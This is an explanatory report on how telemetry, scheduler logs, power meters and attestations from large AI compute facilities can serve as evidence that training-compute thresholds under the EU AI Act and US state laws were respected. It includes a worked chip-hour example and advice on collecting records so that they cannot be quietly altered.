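# Telemetry and Audit Logs as Evidence of How Large AI Compute Facilities Are Used

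## What compute records are and when they count as evidence

A large AI compute facility is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialised chips for developing and running AI models. As the chips work, the equipment around them produces records. Some are *telemetry*, automatic measurements of things like power draw and memory use. Others are *audit logs*, time-ordered lists of events such as the start of a job or a change of settings. Companies keep both mostly to bill customers and find faults.

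These records matter to regulators because some rules depend on how much computation is used. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, no longer in force, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An outsider cannot determine that number from a finished model, so checking a developer's report requires records from the machines that did the work. The *operator* runs those machines and controls their hardware and software. A *tenant* rents chips from the operator and controls only its own software. A *verifier*, which might be a regulator, an auditor or another state, wants to check a *declaration*, which is the operator's or tenant's statement of what work ran, where and for how long.

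### Inside the facility

*Accelerators*, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), are the chips that do the heavy arithmetic. They sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and network cards. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a 24,000-GPU cluster in which each server holds eight GPUs and nine network cards. Newer designs link more chips tightly together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how one developer trained a recent model, describes racks of 72 GPUs in which each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with its neighbours, counting both directions. Between racks, each GPU's bandwidth drops to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

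Developers pay for such networks because training one model takes many chips working in step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is an operational study of a training cluster with 63 servers. The servers combine their results at every training step, so a single slow one stalls the whole job. The cluster keeps traffic between GPUs, storage traffic and management traffic on physically separate networks. This separation also makes the records easier to interpret, because heavy traffic between two servers on the GPU network is a sign that they were working on the same job.

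A *job scheduler*, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns chips to jobs and sets when each job runs. In a cloud, a wider layer of software called the *control plane* takes customers' requests, allocates machines and tracks use for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a provider can rent out a server. The provider can keep a layer of its own software, called a *hypervisor*, underneath the customer's, or it can rent out the server as "bare metal". With bare metal, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server, and the provider controls only the network around it.

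GPUs typically account for more than 70 per cent of a rack's power, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images and permits. It estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, with the capacity of about 1.475 million H100s (an older NVIDIA GPU used as a unit of comparison). Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to a site's power needs, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

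A verifier can learn little from a facility's size alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a site can run many workloads at once or serve several users, and that the paper's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 per cent of the time.

### Training, inference and utilisation

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts them in repeated steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model to get its predictions (the *forward pass*), works back through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the errors (the *backward pass*), and shifts the weights slightly to reduce those errors (the *weight update*). *Inference* means using a model to answer a request, and it needs only the forward pass.

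Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. A backward pass takes roughly twice the FLOP of a forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A training step includes both passes, so it takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same material. This difference is one physical reason to hope that records can be used to distinguish training from inference.

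Current practice mixes training and inference. Much of the later training of a model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is then trained to favour the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes initial training on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, followed by a reinforcement learning campaign of about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs, with between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs on inference for each one on training itself. Around four fifths of the GPUs in that training campaign were therefore doing inference, and a verifier who looked at one of them alone could easily put it in the wrong category.

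"Utilisation" also needs care because it can mean two different quantities. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines *GPU utilisation* as the fraction of time in which the GPU was executing any program. *Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) is the amount of arithmetic that a model's training requires, divided by the amount the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can have a high GPU utilisation and a low MFU.

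### The kinds of record

Most of the studies here use NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA offers two standard interfaces for reading a chip's telemetry, NVML for basic readings and DCGM for more detailed counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates arithmetic use across a whole fleet from one DCGM counter and the chip's clock speed. An *attestation* is a report that identifies a device and the firmware or software it runs. The device signs the report with a key in its hardware. The table lists these alongside the other records a facility holds.

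| Record | What it shows | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | How busy each chip is; its memory use, power, temperature and clock speed | The operator, through the server's system software; on bare metal, the tenant |
| Scheduler and control-plane logs | Which job or customer had which chips, and when | The operator; a tenant may also run its own scheduler on rented machines |
| Network counters and flow logs | How much data moved between servers, and in or out of the facility | The operator, even on bare metal |
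| Storage logs | When a job read data or saved a copy of a model, and how much it moved | Whoever runs the storage, usually the operator |
| Billing records | What hardware a customer rented and for how many hours | The operator |
| Power meters | Electricity use of a server, a rack or the building | The operator; for the building's main meter, the electricity supplier |
| Attestation reports | Which device is present and what firmware or software it runs | The hardware holds the key; the operator or tenant passes on the report |

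Operators designed these systems to keep a facility running, which affects what data they keep. The architecture in NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a guide for cloud companies, filters and samples data before storage, then keeps a fast-access copy for one to two weeks and a long-term copy for months to years. The 21.9-day run above is longer than the fast-access period, so an auditor who arrives at the end of such a run depends on whatever the operator chose to send to long-term storage for records of its early days.

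In one commercial setting, companies already routinely share such data with an outside party. NVIDIA's *Telemetry Requirements* oblige companies that supply capacity to its DGX Cloud service to deliver metrics and logs from five parts of their networks, preferably within 120 seconds. These suppliers are NVIDIA's business partners and have little reason to mislead it.

### Four conditions

A record can support a finding about compute use only if it is genuine and complete, it measures what the finding is about, and its measurement error is known.

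To count as evidence, a record must first be genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator can spoof or replay NVML readings. The operator could save a day of readings from a GPU doing inference, then resend them to the verifier while the same GPU trains a model. Every value would look right, because a real GPU produced it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adds that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualise the GPU, and that current GPU models offer little telemetry an outsider can trust.

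Gaps in records can arise without bad intent. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) studied a university cluster with 880 installed GPUs but excluded some because the measuring tools did not work reliably with certain chip generations. Such an exclusion matters little in a study of energy use, but it could invalidate a compliance check, since an operator with something to hide would use the excluded chips. Records from part of a facility can prove that a run exceeded a threshold if the chips they cover did enough computation on their own to cross it, but they cannot prove that the operator stayed under it.

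A complete and honest record can still measure the wrong thing, and GPU utilisation is the usual example. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) illustrates this with a program that does nothing but loop for 20 seconds on varying numbers of an A100 GPU's 108 compute units. Under the definition given earlier, a loop on a single unit counts as 100 per cent utilisation, although it uses less than one per cent of the chip. Anyone who read that figure as a measure of arithmetic would overstate the amount done about a hundredfold.

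Power readings also contain measurement error. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor samples only 25 per cent of the running time. During the rest, the chip can draw a very different amount of power without affecting the readings. By checking against an external meter, the researchers cut the error in measured energy by 35 per cent on average and by as much as 65 per cent in some tests. NVIDIA added instantaneous readings in a driver update of May 2023, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) still lists low sampling rates among the sensors' problems. A verifier can use an imperfect sensor once its error has been measured. Until then, the verifier can't put a defensible margin around an energy total from these readings or settle a claim that lies close to a threshold.

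### A watched tenant and a watched operator

Whether a verifier can rely on the first two conditions depends mostly on who is monitoring whom. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant trying to deceive its provider from a hardware operator trying to deceive an outside regulator.

The tenant is in the weaker position because it chooses which programs to run but does not control the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. On an ordinary rental, it therefore cannot forge the provider's counters. This protection is weaker on bare metal, where the provider has trouble collecting on-chip data at all. The tenant can still change the work itself, for example by mixing training with inference so that accurate counters are misleading. It can also split a training run across several providers so that none of them sees the total. This is called *structuring*, after the way money launderers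 break up bank transactions.

An operator under outside scrutiny controls nearly everything in the table above and can switch records off, edit them or invent them. Rahman and Tajdari can extend their method to this case only by assuming protective hardware that stops the operator from disabling or altering the counters and from feeding synthetic readings into the verifier's channel. These are large assumptions that software alone cannot satisfy.

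The other route is to measure from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares an operator's declaration with the electric current flowing into the GPU, measured by an external sensor. This method doesn't require trust in the chip's software, but it still needs good records because it learns what permitted work looks like from recordings of declared work. Incomplete or corrupt recordings can undermine it.

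A site's owner may rent it out, use it, or do both. In Epoch AI's list of owners and users, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it, while Oracle owns the Abilene site and OpenAI uses it. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Cursor and Anthropic, so the same logging system covers the chips SpaceXAI rents out and its own work. A verifier might reasonably accept those logs as evidence of the tenants' use but ask for more evidence of SpaceXAI's use, since there the owner is reporting on itself.

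### Cloud providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues built a regulatory proposal on the tenant's weaker position, a year after Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring compute to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Their proposal would give much of the work to cloud providers, on the model of banks, which already identify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions. A provider would secure models against theft, keep records of each large customer's use, check the customer's declarations against those records, and enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off access. For example, a customer with a very large cluster might declare that it is training several small models, which would avoid a reporting duty that one large model would trigger. The provider would compare the declaration with the pattern of use and refer the case to the regulator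 if the two did not match. Routine data would stay with the provider.

The proposal depends on the technical claim that it is possible to tell how much compute a job used and what type of work it was, mostly from data that providers already hold.

The first is easier. A provider can estimate a customer's compute use from billing data alone by multiplying the peak speed of the rented chips by the hours of rental and an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues treat the result mainly as an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used for any single run. This limit holds only if the assumed utilisation is not too low. Counters on the chips and the network can make the estimate more precise.

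They expected large training runs to be recognisable by the number of chips, a fairly constant load, distinctive traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. They drew on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, which indicated that companies often collect such data already, and on earlier research in which a classifier reached 95 per cent accuracy. They rated compute accounting "feasible" and the classification of large workloads "likely feasible". They considered it impossible at the time to check finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, without looking at the customer's own code or data.

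The interviews are decent evidence that the data exist, but they give much less reason to think the data are sufficient. The 95 per cent figure was for distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures, not training from inference, and Heim and colleagues themselves listed reasons to discount it. The researchers in such studies had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

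Their answer to structuring has a similar weakness. They argued that if the threshold sits just above the compute used for today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to split its run across more than ten providers to stay under the threshold at each one, and few providers are big enough. But a developer content with a run of twice the threshold would need only three. Each provider would also still have to recognise its own share as training.

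They also acknowledged that the scheme is weakest where the provider and developer are the same firm or close financial partners, since both then gain from false reports. They suggested whistleblower programs and direct inspections for such cases, which would mean that outsiders monitor the provider as well.

This argument was about feasibility, and it relied on what providers reported collecting and on experiments in which nobody tried to evade detection. Its case study was Executive Order 14110, which the US government rescinded in January 2025. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari identified the proposal as one that requires providers to detect disguised training. They then built a classifier on basic GPU telemetry and tested it against 20 families of evasion strategies.

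## Turning a rule into claims that records can test

Compute thresholds apply to models, but a facility's records list chips, jobs, hours and watts, with no entry for a model. One model may also use several sites over a year. So before anyone collects evidence, someone has to rewrite the rule as a claim about chips and hours that the records could disprove.

That statement must specify whose work, which chips, what period and what quantity it covers, and how much error the verifier will tolerate. If any of these is left unspecified, an operator can break the rule in substance and still make a true declaration.

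### A worked example

A lawyer for the operator could find several loopholes in even a precise-sounding claim such as "no undeclared training run above 10²⁵ FLOP at this site this quarter".

The claim doesn't specify whose runs it covers. It should cover those of the operator and every tenant, including tenants on bare metal. Otherwise the operator could rent chips to an affiliate and leave out the affiliate's run. The claim also needs a deadline for declarations, or the operator could wait until the auditor arrives and then declare any run the auditor is about to find.

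"This site" should mean every accelerator present at any time in the quarter, including spares and late deliveries, listed by serial number. The list should come from delivery records and a physical count, because the monitoring system omits any chip that nobody connected to it.

The quarter needs exact start and end times and a rule for runs that span more than one quarter. A run that uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December and the same again in January stays below 10²⁵ in each quarter but exceeds it overall. Counting from the start of training would include both months, but the verifier would then also need records from earlier quarters.

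"Training run" is the hardest term to define. An operator could stop a run, save the weights and start again under a new job name, so the claim should count all training of the same weights. This includes *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model, often for a narrower purpose. The claim should also state whether the inference inside reinforcement learning counts. Counting it is the cautious choice, because it can occupy most of the GPUs, as it did in the training that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, and excluding it can greatly reduce the total.

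The claim might then read:

> Between 00:00 UTC on 1 October 2026 and 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027, no user of the accelerators on the attached inventory brought any model's training total at this site above 10²⁵ FLOP. A model's total runs from the start of its training and includes the training of models derived from it, as well as inference that produced training material. It excludes runs that the operator declared before they began. The verifier will accept the claim if the largest undeclared total consistent with the records, at 95 per cent confidence, is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

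To test it, the verifier converts the threshold into chip-hours:

chip-hours needed = threshold ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP per second × MFU)

An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours, and at an MFU of 50 per cent it takes 5.6 million. A 92-day quarter has 2,208 hours, so a site with fewer than about 1,250 H100s could not complete the run within the quarter even at peak speed. For a site that small, the chip inventory alone may be nearly enough to show that no such run was completed there in the quarter.

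Suppose a larger site has 20,000 H100s, which gives 44.2 million installed chip-hours in the quarter. The declarations cover 9.0 million hours of training and 30.0 million of inference, and the logs show 4.0 million hours of idle time and downtime. That leaves 1.2 million hours of *unaccounted compute*, which is installed chip-hours minus declared work, idle time and downtime. If measurement error could add 0.8 million, the true figure might be as high as 2.0 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need at least 2.8 million, so the unaccounted hours could not contain an undeclared run of that size.

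That result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second, and the run would fit into 2.0 million hours at about 70 per cent of peak speed. The verifier would then need evidence that the chips had not used 8-bit precision, or that no real run could sustain that speed.

The subtraction also relies on the operator's account of the other 43 million hours. At 16-bit precision and an MFU of 50 per cent, the unaccounted hours could supply 2.0 million of the 5.6 million that the run needs. The remaining 3.6 million could come from hours declared as inference, and would make up 12 per cent of them. A method for telling training from inference would have to detect mislabelling on that scale to be useful here. False idle time would be a bigger problem, because if the 4.0 million hours declared idle were really busy, they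 and the unaccounted hours would be enough for the run without any mislabelled inference. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the chips declared idle were idle, such as their power draw.

The tolerance for error has to cover false alarms as well. A detector's *false-positive rate* is the share of permitted work it wrongly flags. If the site ran 5,000 inference jobs in the quarter and the rate was 1 per cent, the verifier would have about 50 false alarms. It would be sensible to agree beforehand that a flag leads to a request for more records, and that only those records can support a finding of breach.

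Even a well-supported claim of this kind covers only one site, but the legal thresholds apply to a model wherever its developer trained it. To test compliance with the law, a verifier has to add up the claims from several sites and trace which weights moved between them.

### What the laws require as of December 2026

The main laws with compute thresholds are the EU's AI Act and three US state laws, from California, New York and Illinois. None of them requires a developer or operator to keep telemetry or job logs as proof of training compute, and all four start from the developer's own figure.

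The EU has the lowest threshold. *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act classes such a model as having *systemic risk*, and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the classification (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

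The EU total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Commission has issued guidelines on how to count them. Generating synthetic data is inference, so even a verifier who could perfectly separate training from inference could not calculate the legal figure without knowing which outputs later became training data.

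Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation includes the computing resources used for training, a figure the provider works out itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and under Articles 91 and 92 it can request further information and evaluate a model. It could use those powers to ask for the job logs behind a compute figure. The provider may no longer have those logs, since the duties on general-purpose models do not include keeping them.

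Facility records are, however, relevant to one part of the Act. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk by its own decision, using criteria in Annex XIII. According to the copy of the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may judge training compute from FLOP or from a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of the training. Billing records, scheduler logs and power meters are directly relevant to those three variables.

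The state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as did the now rescinded Executive Order 14110. Their definitions include integer as well as floating-point operations, so a verifier has to count low-precision integer work that the EU's wording leaves out. All three laws also count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer applies to an earlier model. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under the EU presumption but not under any of the three state laws.

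California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, lists what a developer must publish when it releases a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. The list does not include training compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer must therefore calculate its total training compute to learn whether the law applies, but these provisions do not require it to show anyone the calculation, and it has nothing to file if it concludes that it is below the threshold.

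An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of the law with annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law omitted them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The audits would have tested whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so even they might not have covered the compute figure.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider how far outsiders could check whether a developer is covered, aiming for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It must also consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them. These aims conflict. The present definition covers a developer that "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations,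 so the developer can tell early whether it is covered. On the first day of such a run, however, the chips' counters have recorded almost no operations. The best evidence of intent at that stage would be a reservation of chips or a training plan.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same definition. It requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. The act does not list compute figures, but the state office in charge can require other information, so it could ask for them. An earlier Senate version had a cost test alongside the compute threshold and explicitly relied on the developer to estimate the cost, defining it "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

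New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to write a memorandum on whether the law covers them and to record their "computing assumptions" in it. An auditor could compare each assumption with the logs. But the memorandum is a legal precaution, and a company could write it without consulting any logs.

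Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, each large developer must then hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

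The audit covers the developer's safety framework and the duties that go with it, and it could involve compute records indirectly. For example, if a framework required new safety tests each time training compute doubled, the auditor could reasonably ask for the logs that show when it doubled. But only developers above 10²⁶ operations must hire an auditor. A developer that puts its own total at 9 × 10²⁵ would not hire one, so an audit cannot catch a false figure that keeps the developer outside the law's scope.

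Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two bills before the US Congress in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on risks from the internal use of models and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on some models that a company uses only internally, including models able to speed up AI research substantially. The duties they describe concern risks and incidents, so a regulator would probably still need another way to check a compute total.

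### Proposals that would need much stronger records

A developer's own figure may be enough for a transparency law, where the usual penalty is a fine, but it would not be for an agreement between rival states, each of which would expect the other to cheat if it could.

Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would allow inference but monitor or ban training above set sizes. Under such a rule, chips may run at full load all year if they are doing inference, so neither total compute nor electricity use can show a breach. Detecting one requires identifying the workload, and it becomes harder as the limit falls. At a limit of 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU figure, a run on H100s at an MFU of 50 per cent needs only about 56,000 chip-hours. The 1.2 million unaccounted chip-hours in the worked example would be enough for around 20 such runs.

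Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, relies more on registration. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post that defends the plan against objections about surveillance, lists its main requirements. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. A data centre that trains AI would enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. Someone would also have to be able to prove that the data centre was running the code it claimed to run.

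An entry in a public database is only a declaration, though publication lets more people challenge it. The other requirements would make it testable. The chip registers would supply the inventory, and therefore the installed chip-hours from which a verifier subtracts. Proof of the code would address mislabelled work, if a facility could reliably produce that proof for every chip.

A register of AI chips does not include phones and ordinary computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and ordinary computers, which is too many to enlist in secret. This argument seems reasonable for the largest models. It is weaker for an agreement with low limits, because developers have already completed a training run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale on AI chips in scattered locations. An inspector who visited only large data centres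 could miss a run like that.

Fist and colleagues recommend developing verification technology faster so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. This suggests they do not think present methods are good enough for such agreements.

### Matching claims to records

To choose evidence, it helps to break these rules into four kinds of claim: how much computation was done, what type of work it was, which chips ran it and where, and which model the developer made available to whom. A rule often involves more than one kind. The worked example needs the first three, because a total is of little use without a complete inventory of chips and a way to separate training from other work.

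Chip identity and location can also matter in their own right, as they do under export controls, which restrict where certain chips may go. An attestation identifies a chip but does not by itself show which building it is in. A delivery record names a building, but the operator could have moved the chip since. Inspectors who compare serial numbers on site can confirm that a chip is in the building, at least on the day of their visit.

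Deployment claims need different records. The state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and they define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. The corresponding claim is that no third party had access before the developer published its report. To test it, a verifier needs logs of who used the model and when. On-chip telemetry is of little help because a GPU does much the same work whether the request comes from a customer or an employee.

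Whether access counts as deployment also depends on its purpose. All three states exclude access that is primarily for developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois also excludes access for research. Suppose a developer gives a university early access to study the model. This would probably not count as deployment in Illinois, but in California or New York it might depend on whether the study counted as an evaluation. An access log would show that the university used the model, but the verifier would need the contract or correspondence to learn why.

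| Claim | Records that bear on it | Records that cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute: "Training of this model used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP here" | Chip inventory; scheduler logs; counters of arithmetic activity, with clock speeds; billing hours, as an upper limit | GPU utilisation, which does not measure arithmetic; the building's power meter, which does not separate one model's training from other work |
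| Workload type: "The chips declared as inference did no training" | On-chip counters over time; traffic between servers; storage logs that show saved copies of a model | Billing records and total electricity use, which can be the same for both; job names, which the user chooses |
| Chip identity and location: "These 20,000 chips, and no others, were at this site" | Attestation reports; delivery and resale records; serial numbers checked on site | Attestation alone, which does not give a location; the monitoring system's own list, which omits unconnected chips |
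| Deployment: "No third party used this model before 1 December" | Release records; access logs that identify the model version and the customer; contracts that state the purpose of access | On-chip counters and power readings, which do not identify the user; traffic volume, which does not identify the model |

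## Collecting telemetry and logs that cannot be quietly changed

The operator has to choose its counters, sampling rate, clock and storage before the period its claim will cover, because nobody can later recover measurements that were not recorded at the time. It also has to protect the records as it makes them, because a verifier has to allow for the possibility that the operator might want to alter them later.

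### Which counters to record

NVML is the easiest source to use. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of its counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the server. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters. Reading them does not measurably slow the work, but none of them measures arithmetic.

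NVML also reports a running total of the energy a GPU has used. If the records have a gap, a verifier can subtract the total before the gap from the total after it to estimate how hard the chip worked in between. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gives no accuracy figure for this total on the A100's chip, so the size of the error is unclear.

DCGM's detailed counters track a GPU's arithmetic more closely than NVML's busy figure does. NVIDIA's guide to them, *Profiling*, defines *SM activity* as the share of time in which the chip's compute units had work, averaged over all the units. The single-unit loop that NVML reports as 100 per cent busy would therefore show about 1 per cent SM activity. *Tensor activity* is the share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits, where most AI arithmetic happens, were working. Other counters cover memory traffic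 and NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A sensible minimum set of measurements to support a claim about total compute would be tensor activity, clock speed and power.

These counters are less useful for identifying the type of work. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a dashboard that uses them to sort GPUs into 12 categories, but its "tensor-heavy compute" category covers both training and large-scale inference.

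DCGM's readings can also mislead an auditor. Some older GPUs cannot run all the counters at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of them. If the operator asks for readings too often, it returns zeroes, which an auditor could mistake for idle time. Engineers' diagnostic tools need the same hardware, so NVIDIA advises engineers to pause DCGM's detailed counters before running them. The pause affects the whole server, and the counters return blanks until someone restarts them. DCGM does come with a program that puts a known load on a GPU, which an auditor can use to check that the counters respond. In NVIDIA's example on an A100, tensor activity climbs from zero to about 93 per cent within a few seconds.

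Profilers give the most detail. They record individual *kernels*, the small programs that a GPU runs for operations such as matrix multiplication. *EROICA* (2025) describes NVIDIA's two main profilers, Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute. Nsight Systems produces a timeline of everything the processors did, and Nsight Compute measures each kernel. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of Nsight Compute at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent. A job then takes 13 to 54 times as long, so no operator could leave the profiler on.

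*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter design, which Tencent ran for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs with less than 2 per cent overhead. It records the name, start time and duration of each kernel, and marks when the forward pass, backward pass and weight update begin and end. A log with those marks would be excellent evidence that a job was training. But the tracer runs inside the training program, so a tenant that wanted to hide a run could leave it out. The design is better suited to a developer that wants to document a declared run.

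### How often, and how much data

A site that takes nine readings a second from each of 100,000 GPUs collects about 7.8 × 10¹⁰ readings a day (9 × 86,400 × 100,000). At four bytes each, that is roughly 311 GB a day before compression, or about 29 TB over a 92-day quarter. This fits on a handful of hard drives, so limited storage is not a good reason for a site of this size to discard the readings.

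More detailed records take more storage. The monitoring tool in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* reads DCGM every 100 milliseconds, the shortest interval DCGM allows, and writes about 1.5 GB a day for a server with four GPUs. The table shows that figure and the size of the kernel traces that Zhou and colleagues measured, both scaled up to 100,000 GPUs.

| What the operator stores | Data per day from 100,000 GPUs | Running cost |
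|---|---|---|
| Hourly averages of nine NVML counters | 86 MB | None measurable |
| Nine NVML counters every second | 311 GB | None measurable |
| DCGM counters every 100 milliseconds | 37.5 TB | About 0.9 per cent of one processor core per server |
| Every kernel, before compression | 86 to 860 TB | Under 2 per cent |

Much of the jump between the second and third rows comes from the storage format. The tool's general-purpose database takes about 40 bytes per row, while the NVML estimate assumes four bytes per reading. General-purpose profilers produce even more data. *Flare* (2025) reports that PyTorch's built-in profiler wrote 5.5 GB for each training step of a model on 512 GPUs. ARGUS compresses its traces by a factor of about 3,700 into statistical summaries for monitoring, and moves the full traces to a separate store.

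Commercial operators often collect telemetry less frequently than once a second. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports an interval of five seconds for GPU readings and 60 seconds for the rest of the system. But collecting data every second uses very few resources. The university cluster in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* collected NVML, DCGM and scheduler data at that rate with less than 0.05 per cent of processor time and about 400 MB of memory per server. Reading power much more than ten times a second adds little, because NVIDIA's sensor only produces new values at about that rate, according to *PowerSensor3*.

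The right interval also depends on the counter. DCGM's detailed counters return an average over the interval, so a longer interval loses detail but still covers all the work. An instantaneous power reading misses any changes between samples. If a reading is labeled only "power", the auditor cannot tell whether it is averaged or instantaneous, so the operator should record the exact field and the driver version.

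Some operators will want to keep only hourly averages. Hourly power averages preserve the energy total but lose most of the pattern that identifies the work. The multi-GPU jobs that *Plenty of Room in the Middle* examined had regular bursts of traffic between chips as they synchronised, and an hourly average hides these bursts. A GPU that trained at 700 watts for half an hour and idled at 100 watts for the other half has the same average as one that served customers at 400 watts throughout. The auditor also can't see when one job ended and another began, or whether an average covers sixty minutes of readings or only forty.

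Averaging can even distort a compute total. One way to estimate how much arithmetic a GPU has done is to multiply an activity counter by the clock speed. Suppose a GPU spends half an hour at 80 per cent tensor activity and 1.8 GHz, then half an hour idle at 0.3 GHz. Multiplying second by second and then averaging gives 0.72. The hourly averages are 40 per cent and 1.05 GHz, and their product is 0.42, which understates the work by 42 per cent.

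An operator that has to store less data should therefore do the multiplication every second and store the hourly sums, along with the number of readings, the minimum and the maximum. It should also keep full readings for a random sample of servers. The verifier should choose that sample after the readings are recorded, because an operator that knew it in advance could put hidden work on the other servers.

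### Clocks, retention and custody

An auditor matches records by time. To find which job was drawing 650 watts on a given chip, the auditor looks up the time of the reading in the scheduler's log. If the clock used for the readings is five minutes behind the scheduler's, the first five minutes of a training run appear to belong to the job before it. All the systems should use UTC, take their time from a common source and log how far their clocks had drifted at each correction. An administrator can set a server's clock to any value, so each server should also log the number of seconds since it last started, a count that resetting the clock does not affect.

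An operator has to keep records covering the whole period of the claim, which may reach back several quarters, and allow time afterwards for the verifier to ask questions. The sensible rule is to keep the full readings until the verifier has accepted the claim and any dispute period has passed. The fast-access copy in NVIDIA's reference design is not kept long enough for this. The design also filters data at a central gateway, so sealing records after that point protects only what the filter let through. To protect the full readings, the operator needs to seal them on each server before they leave it.

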